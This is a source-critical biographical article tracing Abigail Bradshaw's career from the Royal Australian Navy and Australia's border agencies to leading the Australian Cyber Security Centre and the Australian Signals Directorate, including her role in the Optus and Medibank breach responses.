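# Abigail Bradshaw's career, from the navy and border security to head of the Australian Signals Directorate

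## The agencies she has worked for

Abigail Bradshaw has been Director-General of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) since September 2024. ASD is Australia's agency for foreign signals intelligence, cyber security and offensive cyber operations. She began her career in the Royal Australian Navy and later held senior posts in the border departments and the Prime Minister's department. In March 2020 she became head of the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC), which is part of ASD.

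Most of these agencies have changed their name, their parent department or both in the past fifteen years, so any account of her career depends on knowing which agency existed when.

### ASD and its cyber security centre

Section 7 of the *Intelligence Services Act 2001* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2001), ASD's governing law, gives the agency eight functions. The first is to obtain intelligence about people and organisations outside Australia from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, known as signals intelligence. The Act, as in force on 22 January 2026, puts the Defence Force's needs first among the purposes of that collection. ASD must also communicate what it collects, in line with the government's requirements.

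ASD also prevents and disrupts cybercrime by people or organisations outside Australia. The Act limits this to serious offences, meaning conduct that would carry more than 12 months' imprisonment in Australia. ASD gives advice and help on protecting electronic information, supports military operations, protects its own specialised technology, and cooperates with other security bodies. It also helps federal and state authorities with cryptography, computing, and search and rescue. The seven-item plain-language list in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Who we are* omits that last kind of help.

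ASD counts offensive cyber operations among its three main activities, although section 7 does not use that phrase. These operations appear to rest on the functions covering offshore cybercrime and military support. One operation, against a Russian criminal network that stored stolen data for other criminals, shows how ASD's functions combine. Powell reported in *ASD leads global strike on cyber crooks*, from an interview with Bradshaw, that the Australian-led effort first collected signals intelligence from the network and then disrupted its servers.

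Although ASD's work is directed overseas, the Act allows it to produce intelligence on Australian citizens and permanent residents. ASD needs a minister's authorisation before it uses covert and intrusive methods to do this. The minister must be satisfied that the person is, or is likely to be, involved in an activity listed in the Act, such as acting for a foreign power or endangering someone's safety. The minister's authorisation lasts six months at most. In some emergencies, the Director-General may give the authorisation if none of the ministers listed in the Act is available.

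The National Security Committee of Cabinet sets ASD's priorities, and the Minister for Defence, Richard Marles, is responsible for the agency. ASD's organisation chart also includes Tony Burke, whose portfolios include Home Affairs and Cyber Security, but the *ASD Corporate Plan 2026-27* shows the reporting line running directly to the Minister for Defence. Two outside bodies oversee ASD. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who has the powers of a standing royal commission, examines whether the agency acts legally and ethically. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security, which has 13 members from both houses, reviews its administration and spending.

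The Director-General's position is unusual for a public servant. The Governor-General appoints the Director-General for up to five years at a time, and the Prime Minister must consult the Leader of the Opposition before recommending anyone. The Director-General controls ASD and its staff, advises the Minister, and must regularly consult the Leader of the Opposition to keep them informed. ASD's employees do not work under the Public Service Act, so the Director-General hires them by written agreement and sets their conditions after consulting them.

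The Australian Signals Directorate's *Portfolio Budget Statements* (2026) lists four officials directly below Bradshaw in May 2026: Stephanie Crowe as head of the ACSC, Cameron Ashe as deputy for signals intelligence and effects, Sarah Collins as deputy for capability and transformation, and Dale Furse as chief operating officer. It puts ASD's resources for 2026–27 at about A$2.59 billion, roughly A$200 million more than the year before. ASD withheld its staff numbers from the document.

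Part of the money is for REDSPICE, a program of about A$9.9 billion over ten years that the government announced in the 2022–23 Budget to expand ASD's intelligence and cyber capabilities. An external advisory board gives the Director-General independent advice on the program's delivery.

Australia belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and ASD's closest foreign partners are the other members' signals agencies. These are the National Security Agency in the United States, GCHQ in the United Kingdom, the Communications Security Establishment in Canada and the Government Communications Security Bureau in New Zealand. A photograph in The Record, a cyber security news site, shows the heads of the five agencies together in May 2024, including Bradshaw's predecessor, Rachel Noble.

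The ACSC is the public face of this work. It opened in 2014. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD and cyber* (2022), it formally moved into ASD after the 2017 Independent Intelligence Review, when ASD also gained its powers against offshore cybercrime. The ACSC is not legally a separate agency, and its head reports to ASD's Director-General. Bradshaw was also a Deputy Director-General of ASD while she led it.

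The Australian Digital Health Agency's *Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre* describes the ACSC as the government's technical authority on cyber security, providing advice and services to government, critical infrastructure, industry and the public. The ACSC monitors threats, and ASD leads the government's response to serious incidents. The Act lets ASD help a private company or individual only under certain conditions, which follow the national government's constitutional powers. For example, the help must protect or facilitate interstate or overseas trade, or involve a telephone-like communications service. In practice, almost any organisation with an internet connection seems to qualify.

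The ACSC cannot compel a company to fix its systems. ASD's threat report for 2025–26 describes the agency as "not a regulator", and *Australia's spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets* (Martin, 2026) quotes that phrase alongside the figures for ASD's warnings. ASD notified organisations of possible malicious activity more than 4,400 times in the year to June 2026. Over 2,200 of those notifications went to individual organisations, and more than half of these drew on formerly secret material. In May ASD alerted 340 organisations to flaws in a web hosting program called cPanel, which led to more than 60 confirmed incidents. The figures are ASD's own, but they explain why a cyber security centre sits inside an intelligence agency, because analysts who watch foreign hackers sometimes learn of an attack before the victim does.

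### The border agencies and the Prime Minister's department

Before July 2015, two federal bodies divided border work. The Australian Customs and Border Protection Service dealt mainly with goods, and the Department of Immigration and Border Protection (called that since September 2013) dealt with people. Border Protection Command, a joint customs and military command, used ships and aircraft from both to patrol Australia's maritime zones against people smuggling, illegal fishing and other threats.

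In May 2015 the Minister for Immigration and Border Protection, Peter Dutton, confirmed in *New Australian Border Force strengthens Operation Sovereign Borders* (2015) that a new agency, the Australian Border Force (ABF), would start on 1 July. By the end of the year, the ABF was to take command of Operation Sovereign Borders, the military-led campaign to stop people reaching Australia by boat without permission. On 26 June Dutton named Roman Quaedvlieg as the ABF's first commissioner in *Appointment of first Australian Border Force Commissioner* (2015). The customs service closed on Tuesday 30 June, according to the timetable in *16 public sector changes from today* (2015), a report from the public-sector news site The Mandarin.

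The ABF began the next day. The Minister for Immigration and Border Protection's *A new era in border protection* (2015), issued on 1 July, describes it as the operational arm of the Department of Immigration and Border Protection. It took over the operational work of both predecessors, including seizing prohibited imports, enforcing immigration compliance and keeping order in detention facilities. The department remained above it, so an official could work on border matters in 2016 without belonging to the ABF.

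Border Protection Command became Maritime Border Command in the same month. In his launch announcement, Dutton said that ABF officers would patrol the maritime domain but did not mention the new name. Other government records have been slow to change. *Maritime Border Command*, an entry in the Australian Government's official directory of government bodies, has the new name in its heading but the old one in its description and postal address. A document that uses the old name may therefore date from well after 2015.

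Maritime Border Command now sits within the ABF, though a naval officer still leads it. The organisation chart for 3 October 2025 shows Rear Admiral Brett Sonter commanding both it and Operation Sovereign Borders, each with its own deputy commander (Australian Border Force, 2025). The title "deputy commander" is therefore ambiguous in this part of government unless the command is named.

Two years after the first change, on 18 July 2017, Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull announced a Department of Home Affairs, which would take over immigration, border protection and other domestic security functions. The Governor-General established the department on 20 December 2017 through an Administrative Arrangements Order, which formally allocates work among departments. The order also abolished the Department of Immigration and Border Protection, and the ABF moved into the new portfolio.

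As it stood in January 2026, the Intelligence Services Act also still used the name of a defunct department, listing the Secretary of the "Immigration and Border Protection Department" among the officials whom the parliamentary committee may ask for a briefing. The old name does no harm there, because the Act defines it as whichever department is administered by the minister responsible for citizenship law. A biography has no such definitions, so if one places an official in Home Affairs before December 2017, or in Maritime Border Command before July 2015, either the date is wrong or the writer has put a later name on an earlier job.

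The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) has been more stable. Officials in its National Security Division advise the Prime Minister on matters such as defence, intelligence and border security, and coordinate the positions of the departments responsible for them. The division does not run operations such as border patrols or signals interception, so the results of a posting there are harder for outsiders to see than those of an operational command.

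### The sources on her career

The most common account of Bradshaw's career is the official biography, and the version on ASD's website is typical. Its five short paragraphs date only two events, her appointment as Director-General in September 2024 and the Conspicuous Service Cross, a military decoration she received in 2005. For the years between her naval service and the ACSC, it lists PM&C, Home Affairs and the Department of Immigration and Border Protection without job titles or dates. The biography is good evidence that she worked in those places, since ASD would have her employment history and little reason to falsify it. It is weak evidence of how well she did the work, because ASD is praising its own head when it says, for example, that she "spearheaded" the government's cyber security partnership with industry.

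Other organisations print near-identical versions of the biography, which is normal when a speaker's office supplies the text. These copies count as one source, because agreement between accounts strengthens a claim only when their writers got the information separately. If the original gave the wrong year for a posting, every copy would repeat the error and appear to confirm it.

The government's 2024 release announcing her appointment is more precise. According to Inside Government's *New DG for Australian Signals Directorate*, which reproduces the release's main points, Bradshaw had been Deputy Director-General and head of the ACSC since March 2020. She would take over on 6 September, subject to approval by the Federal Executive Council, the body through which ministers formally advise the Governor-General. *Abigail Bradshaw Appointed to Take Over Australian Signals Directorate as New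 Director-General*, in the trade publication GovConExec, gives the same March 2020 date but cites Defence's announcement, so it isn't independent confirmation. The release was issued before the Council's approval and shows only that she was expected to take office. Later documents, such as the corporate plan she signed as Director-General, confirm that she did.

Transcripts of parliamentary committee hearings are the best check on a title or date in an official biography, because they give each witness's name and position on the day and the people who produce them have no stake in Bradshaw's reputation. They also record what she said under questioning, sometimes from members who were hostile to the policy at issue. They reveal little about operations, because the joint committee on intelligence may not review particular ASD operations or the agency's sources and methods, and it cannot make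 a witness disclose operationally sensitive information. Former colleagues are also unlikely to describe operations, since staff who disclose ASD's information without authority risk up to ten years in prison.

Press reports vary in their value as evidence. Some repeat a press release. Some record her words at a public event, as Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026) does for a speech in Canberra, and these are solid evidence of what she said and of the office she held that week. A few contain reporting that appears in no official document. Capital Brief's *Abigail Bradshaw named as new top cyber spy* cites the outlet's earlier story that the Prime Minister and Marles had settled on her, and adds that she "had long been considered the logical successor" to Noble. The first claim proved right when the government announced her appointment. The second is a judgement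 about opinion in Canberra, which is plausible enough given her post but can't be checked against any document.

Independent reporters and analysts still depend on ASD for most of what they know about its performance. According to a 2026 analysis of REDSPICE in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, claims of significant progress relied largely on the agency's own reporting, and outsiders could verify little of it. Even a careful newspaper account of an operation has the same weakness when it is based on an interview with Bradshaw.

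## Navy, border security and Prime Minister's department, to 2020

Before she moved to the ACSC in March 2020, Bradshaw served in the navy, helped run Australia's maritime border patrols, held two posts in the immigration and border departments and then worked for the Prime Minister's department. Her fullest official biography is in *Our Board*, from the Cyber Security CRC, a research organisation whose board she is on. It lists all of these posts but gives no dates. The text must date from between 2020 and 2024, because it introduces her as head of the ACSC, although the heading above it gives her present title. Singapore International Cyber Week's *Speaker* has the same account of these years almost word for word.

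### The navy and the Conspicuous Service Cross

Bradshaw, who has degrees in law and Asian studies, began her career in the Royal Australian Navy. Her biographies do not give the years she joined and left, or the branch she worked in. The 2005 honours list, in which she received the Conspicuous Service Cross, gives her rank as lieutenant commander, the naval equivalent of an army major.

The Cross recognises outstanding devotion to duty, or outstanding achievement through exceptional skill, judgement or dedication, in non-warlike situations. Australia created it in 1989. Defence Force members of any rank can receive it, and 1,129 people had received it by November 2019. Separate decorations recognise leadership in combat. In the same list, the commanding officer of HMAS Stuart received the Distinguished Service Cross for his service in the Middle East, including his leadership during a suicide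 boat attack in April 2004.

Bradshaw received her award for work on military pay. A published summary of the citation reads only "Remuneration of ADF [Australian Defence Force] personnel", so it's unclear what she did. Her legal training may have been useful, since an independent tribunal sets Defence Force pay, but that is a guess. Pay seems to have been getting attention at the time, since a member of the Army's Trade Pay Review Team received a related award, the Conspicuous Service Medal, in the same list. The navy's four other recipients of the Cross had command, shipboard or training jobs, including command of the submarine group.

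The award is the best-documented fact of her early career because the list was compiled in 2005, when nobody could have been trying to flatter a future head of ASD. It does little to support a broader statement in the Prime Minister of Australia's 2024 release, *New Director-General of the Australian Signals Directorate appointed*, which includes the navy among the roles behind her experience in "cyber security, intelligence and Australia's national security". She may have done intelligence work in the navy, but the only naval work on record is about pay.

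### Deputy commander of the border patrols

According to her biography, Bradshaw was Deputy Commander of Maritime Border Command "during the height of the people smuggling trade". The name does not match that period, because the command took it in July 2015, when very few boats were still coming.

Most of the boats came in the years just before. A rescue official named Lloyd testified that 272 asylum boats had arrived since August 2010, Inside Story reported. In the 2013 Eureka Street article *Australia and Indonesia's deadly games of pass-the-parcel*, a critic counted 18 sinkings and more than 950 deaths over four years. Arrivals peaked in 2012 and 2013, then almost stopped after the government launched Operation Sovereign Borders in September 2013. By 2017 the Department of Immigration and Border Protection was telling Parliament about a backlog it called a "legacy of 50,000 non-citizens"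 who had come by boat.

Bradshaw probably held the job in about 2012 or 2013, when the organisation was still Border Protection Command, and the biography uses the name current when it was written. It seems less likely that she or her office misremembered whether the boats were arriving. Still, it's possible that she served after July 2015 and that the phrase about the height of the trade is wrong.

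The source for Bradshaw's post as deputy commander of the patrol command is her official biography. Migration Alliance's *DIBP top structure chart and senior staff* (2015) lists the heads and deputy heads of the immigration department and the customs service in March 2015, as the two were merging, and does not include her. But the list does not go down to the level of the patrol command, so she could have held the post then or earlier.

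An early date would also raise a question about her employer. In a 2013 review of a search and rescue case, the Australian Customs and Border Protection Service treated Border Protection Command as part of its organisation, with Defence ships and aircraft assigned to the command. The 2024 release does not list the customs service among her former employers. Its list may be incomplete, since it begins with "including", or the writer may have counted the customs service as part of the department that absorbed it. The command also had navy staff, so the title alone does not show who employed her.

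The Parliament of Australia's *Question Taken on Notice* (2014) describes how the command worked early that year. A senator had asked who was monitoring Australian vessels during their "incursions" into Indonesian waters. According to the written answer, the commander ran operations from a headquarters in Canberra. A one-star military officer led a forward headquarters in Darwin and answered to the commander for the use of Defence ships and aircraft. Navy and customs staff of various ranks kept watch and handled the daily work. A deputy commander would probably have spent most of the time at the Canberra headquarters.

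An internal review by the Australian Customs and Border Protection Service gives a timeline of the Darwin headquarters' search for an asylum boat in June 2013. The headquarters asked the national rescue centre whether it would take the lead, and the centre replied that the incident was still a surveillance task. At 3.37 the next morning the centre said it had not declared a search and rescue phase, because the boat had probably drifted out of the original area before the searchers arrived. The deputy commander rang the centre's manager of search and rescue operations at 8.30 to raise concerns about the boat, and the centre declared an alert at 9.16. That afternoon an air force patrol aircraft sighted submerged debris and life jackets.

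The call may have prompted the alert, but the timeline shows only that the alert came after it. The timeline gives the deputy commander's title but not a name. Because the dates of Bradshaw's term are unknown, there is no basis for crediting her with the call or blaming her for the hours before it.

Cases like this were central to the dispute over maritime border policy. The government's argument has changed little since then. In *Opening Statement*, Sonter (2025) told senators that protecting the maritime borders was critical to Australia's sovereignty, its economy and the safety of its communities and environment. In *CJATF*, Sonter (2024) called Operation Sovereign Borders successful and thanked about 1,200 people working on the maritime border, 743 of them at sea. Ministers have also argued that stopping the boats prevents drownings.

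Critics accused the authorities of responding too slowly to boats in trouble. The Eureka Street writer cited a boat that capsized on the way to Christmas Island in June 2012, drowning 90 people. The writer thought such disasters happened too often where responsibility passed between Australia's border patrols, its rescue authority and Indonesia's poorly resourced rescue service. Lloyd said in the rescue authority's defence that 209 of the 272 boats had been in contact with rescuers and that all but eight had arrived safely. He also asked what rescuers could do when people on board gave them misleading information.

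The Inside Story writer answered him with figures from the customs service's review. In 2012, 93 per cent of incoming boats made distress calls, and the review classed only 21 per cent of those calls as unnecessary. Both sets of numbers can be true, since a boat in real distress may still reach land with help. But the customs figures weaken the suggestion that false alarms were the main problem. They are also more credible than a critic's own count would be, because the customs service had no reason to exaggerate the danger.

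The other complaint was secrecy, which also limits what can be learned about Bradshaw's work if she stayed on after September 2013. In a separate article, Eureka Street described an interception about 43 nautical miles south of Java. The minister, Scott Morrison, and the operation's commander, Angus Campbell, would say only that everyone on the boat had been "accounted for", though by then the passengers had been safe on an Australian vessel for many hours. Officials who would not confirm a successful rescue were unlikely to publish who at headquarters had made which decision.

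### Europe and the risk office

Two organisation charts give firmer evidence for her next posts. The Department of Home Affairs chart for 21 May 2018 lists "Abi Bradshaw" as First Assistant Secretary for Enterprise Strategy, Risk and Performance, and Chief Risk Officer. A first assistant secretary runs a division and ranks below the deputy secretaries, who report to the head of the department. Two assistant secretaries worked under Bradshaw, one for strategy and risk and the other for governance and performance.

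A chief risk officer looks for what could go wrong in an organisation's own work, such as a failed computer project or a breach of the law, and checks that someone is responsible for preventing it. The job is mostly internal management. The post in the department was not a cyber security role, as there was a separate National Cyber Security Adviser, Alastair MacGibbon.

Based on the chart, Bradshaw's division appears to have been in the group run by Rachel Noble, then a deputy secretary, who was Director-General of ASD when Bradshaw joined it in 2020. The chart also lists Dale Furse and Cameron Ashe, who later reported to Bradshaw at ASD, in other parts of Home Affairs.

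Another Department of Home Affairs document, an undated chart, lists Bradshaw as Regional Director for Europe and Peta Dunn as Chief Risk Officer. It is probably the older of the two, because by 21 May 2018 Meredith Byron was acting in the Europe post, Adam Meyer was due to take it over in June, and Dunn had moved to a division dealing with immigration integrity. Bradshaw therefore seems to have gone to Europe first and become Chief Risk Officer when she came back.

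Bradshaw's biography calls her the department's "inaugural" Chief Risk Officer, which is difficult to accept because Dunn had the title before her. The claim could be true of Home Affairs, which was created in December 2017, if Dunn held the post in the old Department of Immigration and Border Protection. Bradshaw could also have been the first to hold the post in the old department, before she left for Europe, and then returned to the role. Or the biography could be wrong. The change of department seems the most likely explanation, but only a date for the older chart would confirm it.

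It would also explain why the sources disagree about where she worked. The fullest biography places both the Europe job and the risk job in Home Affairs. The 2024 release and a 2026 biography, ASPI's *Abigail Bradshaw CSC*, list Home Affairs and the Department of Immigration and Border Protection separately. If she went to Europe before December 2017, she started that job in the old department, and the fullest biography has again used a later name.

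Her biography describes the overseas job as leading "offshore resources covering Europe and Sub Saharan Africa". The department's staff abroad handle visas and work with foreign immigration and border agencies. According to the Department of Immigration and Border Protection's *Corporate Plan 2015–19*, the department had almost 15,000 people in more than 60 offices across more than 50 countries. Those figures include staff in Australia, and there is no figure for the part she ran.

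Bradshaw's responsibility for Africa is less certain than her responsibility for Europe. Both charts list Fiona Andrew as a separate regional director for the Middle East and Africa. However, the government's online directory listed a Regional Director Europe and Sub Saharan Africa in 2025, so the combined post did exist at some point. Bradshaw may have taken on sub-Saharan Africa for part of her term, or the biography may describe her old job by the region it covered later.

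### Her connection to the Australian Border Force

Bradshaw's connection to the Australian Border Force (ABF) is through her work in the departments around it. Neither the fullest biography nor the 2024 release mentions the ABF. In May 2018 she had an ordinary public service title, while the ABF had its own chart at about that time, with ranks such as assistant commissioner, commander and chief superintendent.

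The patrol command could link Bradshaw more closely to the ABF, since it is now part of the ABF. But if she was its deputy commander in 2012 or 2013, she left before the ABF existed. If she served after July 2015, she worked within the ABF's structure, though not necessarily as an ABF officer. The ABF's chart distinguishes teams of ABF officers from "blended teams" that report to the ABF. She can accurately be called a former senior official of the border departments, but there is no good basis for calling her a former ABF officer.

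### The Prime Minister's department

Bradshaw then moved to PM&C as head of its National Security Division. According to her biography, she advised the National Security Committee of Cabinet and the Prime Minister. When a department wants the committee to approve a new power or a large purchase, for example, PM&C officials find out what other departments think and advise the Prime Minister on whether to agree. The committee also sets ASD's priorities, so she would have seen how ministers dealt with intelligence agencies before she helped run one.

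The biography does not date this post, but she was still at Home Affairs on 21 May 2018, and her next job was at an agency the government created in January 2020. She therefore led the division for at most about 20 months, mainly while Scott Morrison was Prime Minister. Her advice to ministers was confidential, and the biography does not connect her with any particular decision.

Her last post before the ACSC was Deputy Coordinator of the National Bushfire Recovery Agency. The government set up the agency within PM&C during the severe fires of 2019–20 to coordinate help for affected communities, with a A$2 billion fund. Andrew Colvin, a former federal police commissioner, led the agency. Bradshaw can have been there for only two or three months, because she took over the ACSC in March.

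In the 2024 release, the Defence Minister, Richard Marles, cited her experience in "crisis management" as one of her qualifications to lead ASD. He did not mention the bushfire agency, but her job there fits that description better than anything else she is known to have done at PM&C. She worked there while the agency was being set up and left before most of the rebuilding began, so the recovery program's results are poor evidence of her performance.

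## Head of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2020 to 2024

In March 2020 Bradshaw became head of the ACSC and a Deputy Director-General of ASD, a month after Noble took over as Director-General. In *Head ACSC speech to Institute of Public Administration Australia*, Bradshaw (2020) called ASD's pairing of spying and cyber defence "poacher and gamekeeper".

### What the job involved

Bradshaw usually spoke of what "we" did, so it is often unclear which of the centre's decisions were hers. But she co-chaired the National Cyber Security Committee, where federal and state officials share information during an incident. In a March 2021 speech, she said the committee used to meet quarterly but had met 100 times in the past year, sometimes at an hour's notice (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2021).

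Because the centre was not a regulator, it depended on companies' cooperation. In *Strong practical help for firms hit by cyberattack* (Australian Financial Review, 2023), Bradshaw told companies that her staff's first priority was to get a victim's systems working again, and their second was to use what they learned to protect others. To protect others, they would ask the victim for copies of disks, memory logs and "indicators of compromise", which are traces of an attacker, such as a malicious web address.

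In her 2021 speech, Bradshaw said that commercial operators were often reluctant to report attacks, probably to protect their business or reputation. A bill then before Parliament, developed by Home Affairs, would require operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks to the ACSC. It would also let the government step in during an extreme case if an operator could not cope, though she said the centre wanted never to need that power. By the time of the 2022 breaches, the law required Optus and Medibank to report attacks, but not to work with ASD on the technical response.

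### The Optus breach

In September 2022 a hacker copied the personal data of millions of customers of Optus, a phone and internet company. Optus's early worst-case estimate was 9.8 million current and former customers. According to a Department of Home Affairs briefing document, the data included addresses and driver's licence and passport numbers for some of them. On 27 September the hacker released 10,000 records on an online forum and demanded $1 million, but later deleted the post and claimed to have lost interest in selling the data.

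The fullest account of the ACSC's response comes from a hearing on 8 November, at which Noble and Bradshaw testified. According to the Australian Senate's *Proof Committee Hansard* (2022), Optus rang ASD just before 7 pm on Wednesday 21 September, and ASD had told the offices of the defence and home affairs ministers by 7.45. Hansford (2022), a Home Affairs official, listed a call that Saturday morning between the home affairs minister, senior officials, ASD's Director-General and an unnamed deputy. The deputy was probably Bradshaw, given her job, but ASD had at least one other deputy.

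Bradshaw told the senators that ASD was in contact with Optus's technical staff almost every day for at least the first five days. Optus had hired a private firm to deal with the break-in, and the ACSC offered to check the firm's advice against what ASD and its Five Eyes partners knew. Within three days the centre had also helped the other phone companies look for weaknesses in their own systems.

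The ACSC published its first advice to Optus customers on 23 September. Bradshaw said the main danger by then was that criminals would use the stolen data for scams or identity theft, so the advice concentrated on those. More than a thousand people called the centre's hotline. Her staff also changed the government's cybercrime reporting site so that any report mentioning Optus went straight to the police, and she said this cooperation led the Australian Federal Police to act. This is her own account, but she gave it to a committee that can treat misleading evidence as contempt.

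Senator James Paterson, the opposition's cyber security spokesman, complained that customers had waited days for advice from the government. Noble replied that Optus had the first duty to inform them. Paterson also criticised the home affairs minister, Clare O'Neil, for attacking Optus in public during the crisis. Bonyhady (2022) reported in *Government goes softer on Medibank* that O'Neil had flatly rejected Optus's claim that the hack was sophisticated. Paterson said corporate security chiefs had told him her criticism made them hesitate to share information with the government.

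The complaint mattered to the ACSC because the centre relied on companies' goodwill. Noble said Optus and Medibank had both kept talking to ASD, but she called a legal "safe harbour" for information companies share with it "a most excellent idea". Bradshaw did not comment on the minister's remarks at the hearing. Senator James Paterson said in an interview that, in her view, companies often suffer breaches because they have neglected basic protections. His account is second-hand and concerns companies in general, so it does not show that she blamed Optus.

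### The Medibank breach

The next month hackers stole 9.7 million records from the health insurer Medibank Private, including names, dates of birth and sensitive medical information. The Australian Foreign Minister's *Cyber sanctions in response to Medibank Private cyber attack* (2024) says that "some" of the records appeared on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities. At a press conference on the day of that statement, the minister, Penny Wong, said most of them had. The British Foreign Office's *UK and allies sanctions Russian cyber hacker* (2024) adds that the leak included data on more than 480,000 health claims.

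This time ASD made the first contact, at about 1.20 pm on 12 October. Medibank had already noticed unusual activity on its network but believed its customers' data was safe. On 19 October it told ASD that data might have been taken. Two days later, ASD and police officers joined the technical team working on the breach, and the ACSC published its first advice to Medibank customers. Noble gave most of this evidence, and Bradshaw gave the date of the advice.

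Paterson argued that the government should have assumed the worst from the start, since Medibank held such sensitive data. Noble answered that ASD received a cybercrime report every seven minutes and had to choose where to send people. Her staff might help a school protect children's records, for example, before helping a company that could afford private experts.

That is a good reason not to send a team on the first day, but a weaker one for delaying advice to customers, because publishing a web page takes far fewer people. Yet the advice came two days after Medibank reported that data might be missing, and Optus customers had waited about as long.

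In January 2024 the Australian government used its cyber sanctions powers for the first time, against Aleksandr Ermakov, a Russian whom it linked to the attack. ASD and the police had worked with the FBI, the NSA, GCHQ and Microsoft to identify him. At the announcement, a journalist asked what use the sanctions would be while Ermakov's gang, REvil, was still active. Bradshaw said that "cyber criminals trade in anonymity" and that naming Ermakov would "most certainly do harm" to his business (Australian Department of Defence, *Press Conference, Canberra*, 2024).

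Her argument is plausible, since other criminals may avoid a partner whom several governments are watching, but it was a prediction. Senator James Paterson welcomed the sanctions but asked why they had taken so long, as he had called for them in November 2022 (*Transcript*, 2024). Marles described identifying Ermakov as "painstaking" work and said investigations into others were continuing. The Australian Department of Defence's *Further cyber sanctions in response to Medibank Private cyberattack* (2025) records more sanctions a year later.

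### Partners in industry and abroad

When Bradshaw arrived, the ACSC already had a platform for sending technical warnings to companies. In 2021 the centre began accepting information from them too. A company that found a malicious link could send it to the ACSC, which checked it and passed it to the other participants in a form their computers could read. Their systems could then block the link without anyone typing it in.

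Another early project, with Telstra and Services Australia, stopped Telstra customers from receiving text messages that impersonated the government's myGov and Centrelink services. Bradshaw called it an "exemplar partnership" in 2020 and wanted to repeat it elsewhere.

According to Bradshaw's figures, the number of partners in the partnership program that ran their own networks rose from 751 in June 2020 to almost 2,500 in November 2022. The transcript, an uncorrected proof, quotes her as calling this 40 per cent growth, although the number had more than tripled. The number of business partners rose from 1,000 to more than 3,700 over the same period. The other 90,000 or so members were individuals who followed the centre on social media and wanted its alerts. The program had 140,000 members by July 2023, but that total is a poor measure of how many organisations were exchanging information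 with the ACSC.

The centre also approached organisations that did not yet know they were in trouble. Bradshaw said in 2023 that she had done this about 148 times, using ASD's intelligence, and that most of the cases never became public. It is not clear what period this figure covers or how many of the approaches she made herself.

Bradshaw's work with foreign agencies included joint warnings. In 2021 the ACSC and its foreign counterparts warned about Iranian state-backed hackers, and Inside Government reported on a later ransomware advisory issued with American and British agencies. When a senator asked about Iran's Revolutionary Guard, Bradshaw said it would not be "at the top of my list" of state groups targeting Australian networks.

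The centre's advice repeatedly stressed speed. In March 2021, after hackers began exploiting flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, Bradshaw urged every affected organisation to install the fix immediately and search for malicious code that intruders had left. She told the 2022 hearing that attackers now exploited some new flaws within days, whereas defenders had previously had weeks or months to respond. The centre had therefore begun advising organisations that they must sometimes update their systems within days.

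### Ransom payments and the national strategy

Bradshaw was involved in two national cyber security strategies. The 2020 strategy came out a few months after she started, so her main role was to implement it. It gave ASD A$1.35 billion over ten years for a package called CESAR, which included funding for the two-way sharing platform. The Record's *Abigail Bradshaw picked as new head of Australia’s cyber intelligence agency* credits her with contributing to the updated strategy for 2023–2030 but does not specify which parts.

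The government had intended to ban ransom payments but left the ban out of the updated strategy. Supporters of a ban argue that each payment finances more attacks, and that criminals would lose interest in Australian companies that could not legally pay. Opponents reply that a hospital or small business with no usable backups might have to choose between breaking the law and closing. A ban could also make victims hide attacks from the agency, which relies on victims to learn about many of them.

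Secrecy about ransomware was already common. *May ransomware blight all the cyber stragglers*, an article from 2021, lists eight large organisations that had suffered ransomware attacks in Australia. Only one of them, the meat company JBS, had admitted paying a ransom, which was $11 million. As an alternative to banning ransom payments, the article describes a scheme in which companies would have to report attacks but would not face legal consequences for doing so. It also says that ASPI, the security think tank, called for the ACSC to publish real-time alerts and a list of ransomware gangs.

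The government continued to discourage payments, and its sanctions made paying Ermakov a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Bradshaw took no position on a general ban in her 2020 and 2021 speeches or at the 2022 hearing. That is normal for an Australian official, since Senate rules protect public servants from having to give opinions on policy.

### Growth under REDSPICE

Noble made the case to the government for REDSPICE, and Bradshaw was responsible for much of the cyber security work it funded. Bradshaw told senators that it would fund staff in Brisbane, Melbourne and Perth to search for intruders on other organisations' networks, with the owners' consent. ASD aimed to recruit 1,900 people under the program and had filled 189 of those positions by November 2022, just under half of that year's target. In July 2023 Bradshaw said that ASD would double in size over the next four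 years and triple its offensive cyber capabilities. These figures are for the whole agency, so they do not show how much the ACSC grew.

Bradshaw did not present offensive operations as a substitute for basic security. "We are not going to shoot our way out of this," she said in 2023.

At the 2022 hearing, Senator David Shoebridge asked how ASD could report meeting its cyber security targets when so many attacks had succeeded. Bradshaw said that Australia's experience was similar to its Five Eyes partners', and that ASD had recorded no incident in its most serious category for two years. A new blocking system had also stopped more than 28 million attempts to reach malicious sites since June 2020. The comparison with other countries is fair, but the number of blocked attempts does not show how many attacks would otherwise have succeeded. ASD had also not finished rating the Optus and Medibank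 breaches, so the two-year record did not yet include them.

### Weak security in government

The most detailed criticism came from the Australian National Audit Office. In March 2021 it reported that none of the seven agencies it tested had fully adopted the "Top Four", a set of mandatory protections that includes installing software fixes and restricting administrators' access. Two agencies, including Bradshaw's former department, PM&C, had wrongly reported fully adopting one of the four.

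The auditors said that ASD, Home Affairs and the Attorney-General's Department "could do more" to help and had no process for checking what agencies reported about themselves. ASD agreed to use its technical tools to help with such checks, but only "noted" a recommendation to hold agencies more strictly to account. The false reports dated from 2018–19, before Bradshaw led the ACSC, but the response to the audit came during her tenure.

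Progress after that was slow. iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD* reports that 15 per cent of agencies had reached the required level on the "Essential Eight", a longer list of protections, in 2024, although the level had been mandatory for many of them since July 2022. The agencies are responsible for their own systems, so most of the blame is theirs, but the low figure suggests that advice from the ACSC was not enough. In January 2024 Bradshaw said that REDSPICE was paying for more teams to help departments, and O'Neil admitted that the government's security was "not where it needs to be".

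### Conflict-of-interest questions

After newspaper reports in November 2025, ASD defended Bradshaw's handling of conflicts of interest, including during her time at the ACSC. In its *ASD Statement regarding reporting by the Australian Financial Review* (2025), the agency said she had made all the appropriate declarations and that it had restricted her involvement in relevant decisions. ASD said that since joining the agency she had taken no part in any decision on whether to award contracts to BAE Systems Digital Intelligence, and that an inquiry by the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security concerned an operational matter and did not relate to her.

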